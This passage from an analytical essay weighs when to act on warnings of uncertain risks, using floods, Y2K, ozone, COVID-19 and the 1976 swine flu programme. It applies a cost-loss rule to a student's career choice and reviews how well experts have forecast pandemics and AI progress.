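Five cases cannot establish which of six features matters most, particularly when the cases are famous for how they turned out. They are more useful for showing that some features are not enough. Experts agree about floods, the damage is easy to see and the remedies are old, yet most households at high risk had no insurance. Agreement, visible damage and a known remedy therefore do not guarantee action, although either success is hard to imagine without a remedy that people believed in.

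Unlike floods, the bug had a known date, so a manager who put off the repair for a year knew exactly how much time was left. It also mattered that the company paying for the repair was the one that would suffer without it, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a householder who buys flood insurance also protects herself. Ozone depletion had no date, but it had another advantage that floods lack, which was that the decision rested with a few producers who could be forced to act together and would lose little by it. COVID-19 had neither advantage in most countries, since almost everybody had to change their behaviour and many lost income at once.

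AI has no known deadline either. The student knows when her course begins and ends, but not when AI will be able to do the work she is training for, so she cannot count back from a date, as a bank preparing for the year 2000 could in 1997. One similarity with the ozone case is that a small number of companies build the most advanced models. Like DuPont in 1986, many of their employees have asked for international arrangements, which would bind competitors as well.

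### Where AI differs

The pace of AI progress depends on what people decide to do. Human behaviour affected how fast COVID-19 spread, but the virus would have kept spreading if everyone had ignored it. AI, by contrast, would stop advancing if people stopped building chips, training models and paying researchers. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* describes several ways to slow it, such as halting a category of work until its developers can be confident it is safe, or moving money and people to other projects. None of these requires a scientific discovery, so AI is in principle easier to control than a pandemic.

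In practice, controlling AI depends on what rivals do. The United States could expect to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. A company or country that slows AI alone gives up income and influence, and may not make the world much safer if others carry on. Each developer can therefore sincerely prefer to go more slowly and still go as fast as it can. Compliance may also be harder to check. Gases from a secret CFC factory end up in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them, but software leaves no such trace.

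Because people set the pace of AI development, acting on a warning can also make it look false. If governments slowed AI because of forecasts for 2028 and nothing dramatic happened that year, the forecasters might look as foolish as the people who prepared for the Y2K bug. Nobody could observe what would have happened without the slowdown.

AI's benefits make the choice harder still. People did not want the virus, and substitutes for CFCs kept food just as cold. With AI, the useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. A model that finds security flaws can help a company repair them or help a criminal break in. A pause that prevents an accident might also postpone a medical treatment. Chilson and Frazier mention a device that restores speech to people who have had strokes, and its users would have good reason to ask what they would lose in a pause. So companies protecting their profits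 are not the only ones who gain when restrictions on AI are delayed.

Acting early on AI can also mean either slowing it down or adapting to it. Slowing it down requires governments and competing companies to agree, so the ozone treaty is the better model for that. A worker can adapt by learning a new skill or saving money, whatever anyone else decides. The year 2000 bug is the better model here, because each organisation could protect much of its own business. Shumer's advice was only about adapting, whereas Yudkowsky and Krakovna were mainly worried about dangers that no household can prepare for.

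Floods and epidemics return, so people who were unprepared for one can do better next time, as South Korea did after MERS. People may also be able to do better after job losses and many AI accidents. But the extinction that some specialists fear would leave nobody to learn from it or to vote for relief.

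## Forecasting records and when it is reasonable to wait

Ignoring a warning can be sensible. Many small businesses did nothing about the year 2000 bug and came to little harm, and far fewer employers cut jobs because of AI in the past year than had expected to. Someone who has watched several such forecasts fail has some reason to discount the next one. Specialists also disagree so widely about AI that nobody could act on all their warnings. Whether it is sensible to ignore a particular warning depends on how likely it is to come true, how much money and effort preparing would take, and how much a person would learn by waiting.

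### When preparing is worth the cost

Suppose that preparing costs C, that it would avert a loss of L if the feared change happens, and that the chance of the change is p. Someone who does nothing loses p × L on average. Preparing is worthwhile when that exceeds C, which means when

p > C / L

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and use it for decisions such as whether a fruit grower should heat an orchard when frost is possible.

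The student about to start a computer science degree could use it too. Suppose she can add a qualification in a second field for $2,000, and it would save her $40,000 in lost earnings if AI takes most junior programming jobs by the time she graduates. Her threshold is 2,000/40,000, or 5%, so she should pay for the qualification if she thinks the chance of that happening is higher.

If the chance is exactly 5%, she would waste her money 19 times out of 20. On average, twenty such decisions would cost $40,000 and prevent one $40,000 loss, so she would break even. People who follow the rule will often look foolish afterwards, but a run of false alarms doesn't show that they were wrong to act. Even if nine out of ten warnings of this kind prove false, the chance that the next one is right is still 10%, which is twice her threshold.

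The calculation should count only the loss that preparing would prevent. If the second qualification would save her $20,000, because AI will have taken some of those jobs too, the threshold rises to 10%. If it would save her nothing, it isn't worth getting at any probability. For the same reason, a household has little reason to prepare for human extinction, however likely it is, but a government that can reduce the risk may have good reason to act.

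The rule also treats every dollar alike. If losing $40,000 would ruin someone, they should act even when the odds are below 5%. People buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average for the same reason. But someone who doesn't have $2,000 can't follow the rule.

### The value of waiting

The simple rule compares preparing now with never preparing, but the student could also decide next year. Suppose that by then she will know for certain whether the change is coming, and that the qualification will cost the same. If the change isn't coming, waiting saves her $2,000. The danger is that it comes too soon for a late start to help. Let s be the chance of that, given that the change is coming at all. Waiting then costs her, on average,

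p × [s × L + (1 − s) × C]

and she should prepare now only if this is more than C. With the same $2,000 and $40,000, her threshold depends heavily on s.

| Chance that next year would be too late (s) | Prepare now if the chance of the change is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% (always wait) |
| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

A student who thinks there is a 20% chance of serious trouble, and a 10% chance that next year would be too late, is right to wait. She will know more in a year but won't be certain, so waiting is worth less than the table implies, and her true threshold is between 5% and the figure shown.

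Fast growth lowers the threshold for acting because it makes a late start more likely to fail. When infections were doubling every four days in March 2020, an official who waited two weeks for better data faced an epidemic about 11 times as large. In AI, during a year's delay, METR's time horizon would grow roughly threefold at the rate METR reported in 2025, and tenfold at the rate it reported in November 2026.

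Whether to wait also depends on which choices a person can reverse. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one option is permanent and more information is coming, keeping the other option open has a value of its own. Their example was building on wild land, which cannot be undone. People therefore have a reason to act early if the harm would be irreversible, and a reason to wait if the preparation would be. The student can spend her savings later if nothing happens, but if she gives up her place at university, she may not be offered it again.

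Extinction would be such a large loss that almost any probability of it seems to exceed the threshold. Governments that followed the rule literally would pay for protection against every imagined catastrophe that was severe enough. To avoid this, they have to ask what evidence supports the probability and whether the proposed measure would lower it.

### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests identified a swine virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. About 230 soldiers turned out to have caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million for it.

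The epidemic never came. From October the government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but stopped in December after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The head of the CDC lost his job soon afterwards.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, found that the specialists' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%. At those odds, ordering the vaccine was probably a good bet. If the chance was 10% and vaccination would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic, the programme's expected benefit was 1,000 lives saved, at $135,000 each. Waiting was also risky, because manufacturers needed months to make the vaccine and influenza can cross a country in weeks.

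But whether to make a vaccine and whether to inject it are separate decisions. Some advisers suggested stockpiling the doses until a second outbreak appeared. By October the virus had not turned up anywhere else for months, so a pandemic was much less likely than in March, yet the government went ahead with vaccinations as planned. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for not deciding in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. The officials had good reason to start production early, but they ignored what they learned during it.

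### Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists this prediction as missed. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading scans, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

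Hinton was an expert on what image-recognition software would do, but his advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and courts would respond to it. Besides reading scans, radiologists carry out procedures and discuss cases with other doctors, and demand for scans kept growing. A medical student who took Hinton's advice would have given up a very well-paid career, so she should have needed strong evidence before acting on it. She could have prepared for the same change and given up much less by training as a radiologist and learning to use the software.

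If medical schools had followed the advice, the mistake would have been hard to undo, since American radiologists train for about five years after medical school. A shortage that became obvious in 2021 would have lasted until at least 2026.

### How well experts forecast COVID-19

Specialists raise false alarms, which are easy to remember, but they also underestimate dangers. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, compared forecasts by 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults, nearly all made between April 7 and 12, 2020. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, virologists and clinicians. Everyone answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year, and for each gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.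 If people judge their uncertainty well, about 75% of such ranges should contain the true figure.

| | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range was right | Public whose range was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | About 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | About 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
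| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | About 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The experts were overconfident, and the public much more so. Being good with numbers helped only a little. The ranges given by the most numerate quarter of the public contained the correct answer between 10% and 27% of the time. The public typically expected a rare disease that would kill one in 25 of the people who caught it, but it was about 25 times as common as they expected and far less deadly.

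Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists, so the study did not test the specialists who advised the government. Most of the experts presumably answered without much thought. But specialists who took more care had similar trouble. In mid-March 2020, 18 American disease modellers predicted how many cases the country would have reported by March 29. The actual total was higher than 15 of them had thought plausible. Their combined range for American deaths by the end of the year included the actual number, but it ran from 195,000 to 1.2 million.

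Epidemiologists have also overestimated death tolls. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of forecasts for the 2014 Ebola epidemic, in which only 37% of the predicted death tolls were within 50% of the actual number. Four of seven best-case predictions were worse than what happened. Weather forecasters judge their uncertainty much better, probably because they find out every day whether they were right.

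So a sceptical reader in April 2020 had good reason to think the experts' ranges were too narrow, but no good reason to prefer her own guess. Widening their range for deaths in both directions would have made her more cautious, and the true figure turned out to be above their range. She also needed to consider which experts she was hearing from. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the more overconfident experts were about world politics, the more often journalists interviewed them.

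### AI forecasts that were too slow or too fast

At a conference in 2006 to mark 50 years of AI research, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another 50 said never. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe that vote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own poll from 2012–13. They asked when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

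The poll is hard to score. AI had not reached that standard by 2022, but if the 10% estimate was right, there was a 90% chance of that outcome. The results also depended on who replied. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on human-level AI that Müller and Bostrom hosted or helped to organise. The median date those 72 gave for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers.

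Forecasts about particular tests are easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares their answers with later results. Specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%, but AI did win one. Its scores on three other tests also surprised both groups. On average, the specialists had given the four results a probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%.

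The four results were closer to one large surprise than to four, because the same advances raise scores on many tests at once. Had the results been independent, the specialists' own forecasts would have implied about a one in 500 chance of all four happening. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. On the 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change.

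The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In 2025 the institute began to survey a standing panel of prominent AI scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

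The panel also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054.

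Other people have expected too much, too soon. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own work and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had counted four misses among five settled forecasts. One miss was Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic, at least, the prediction was more late than wrong, since Claude was writing over 80% of the company's code by mid-2026. Todd thinks people would have done well to take what AI company heads predicted for the next six months and expect it in six to 18 months instead.

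Forecasters can predict AI's abilities accurately and still misjudge its effects on society. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports predictions by 421 people who follow AI closely, half of whom expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030. They predicted a score of 40% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how quickly AI would come to the public's mind, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

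AI's abilities have recently advanced faster than experts predicted, but some experts expected AI to affect jobs sooner than it has. The student therefore has reason to move a cautious forecast of AI's programming ability earlier, and to be more sceptical of any predicted date by which employers will stop hiring programmers.

### From 2027 to 2050

By late 2026 serious forecasts of very capable AI differed by more than 20 years.

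| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Panel of experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
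| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same as the experts | Median 2047 |

The first milestone concerns one occupation, research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AIs do its research without humans than have the world's best human researchers do it without AI. The AI would count even if it were secret and extremely expensive. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

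The panel's milestone is much broader. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines it as an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the people it replaces. Panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and the medians are conditional on this happening before 2100. AI could replace Anthropic's researchers in 2027 and still fail this test in 2040 because it fell short in one other occupation, such as diplomacy.

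The definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project's second milestone requires at least as much ability as the panel's, yet its forecasters give it roughly even odds before 2028, while the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of the panel's milestone by 2039. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about what would happen once AI can do AI research. It might master other office work within months if it then improves itself quickly, but this could take decades if that work requires data, experiments or experience that research skill can't replace.

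The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and before METR's October report on Anthropic, which was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

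One surprising measurement can justify a large revision, but this one is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, and readers cannot see much of the evidence behind the estimate. If the speed-up were only 1.3-fold, the case for 2027 would be considerably weaker. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had also moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026).

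Specialists who worry about AI disagree among themselves too. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, put the chance of that at around 6%.

The panel survey asked superforecasters, experts and members of the public when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. This supports the finding from Anthropic's survey that the public expects abilities to arrive later. It also suggests that people don't have to work in AI to expect fast progress, since most superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting world politics.

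### What a non-specialist can infer

The student can't settle the matter by finding out who has the best record. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought AI, pandemics or nuclear war would be by 2100, and good short-term forecasters held views across the whole range.

She should not average the dates either, because the decision rule requires a probability. Halfway between 2027 and 2050 is late 2038, which none of these forecasters gave as their best guess. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that the milestone would arrive before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying the two shows that even this slower forecast implies roughly a 20% chance of enormous change by 2039, when a student who is 18 now will be 31 and early in her career.

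The relevant period for her degree ends in 2029. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the AI Futures Project is right. If it is, she puts the chance that AI takes most junior programming jobs before she graduates at 50%. Otherwise, she puts it at 5%. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. This is well above her 5% threshold for a step she must take now or never, but below her 17% threshold for a step she could take next year with a 25% risk of being too late. She can therefore decide to do some things now and put others off without knowing which group is right.

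Uncertainty about dates can strengthen the case for acting. Imagine two people who both think AI is most likely to transform office work in 2045. Each person's uncertainty follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of five years for the first person and 15 for the second. The first then gives a 0.1% chance of the change happening before 2030, and the second gives 16%, so the second has more reason to prepare. Someone who does nothing because "nobody knows when" is acting as if they were as confident about the date as the first person. For someone whose best guess is 2027, however, greater uncertainty lowers the chance of the change happening before 2029.

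Waiting is most useful to people who have decided what they are waiting for, which the officials of 1976 had not done. The student could start her degree and build up some savings. She could also decide now to switch subjects if the companies she wants to join have halved their hiring of new graduates by the end of her first year, when she will still have two years left.
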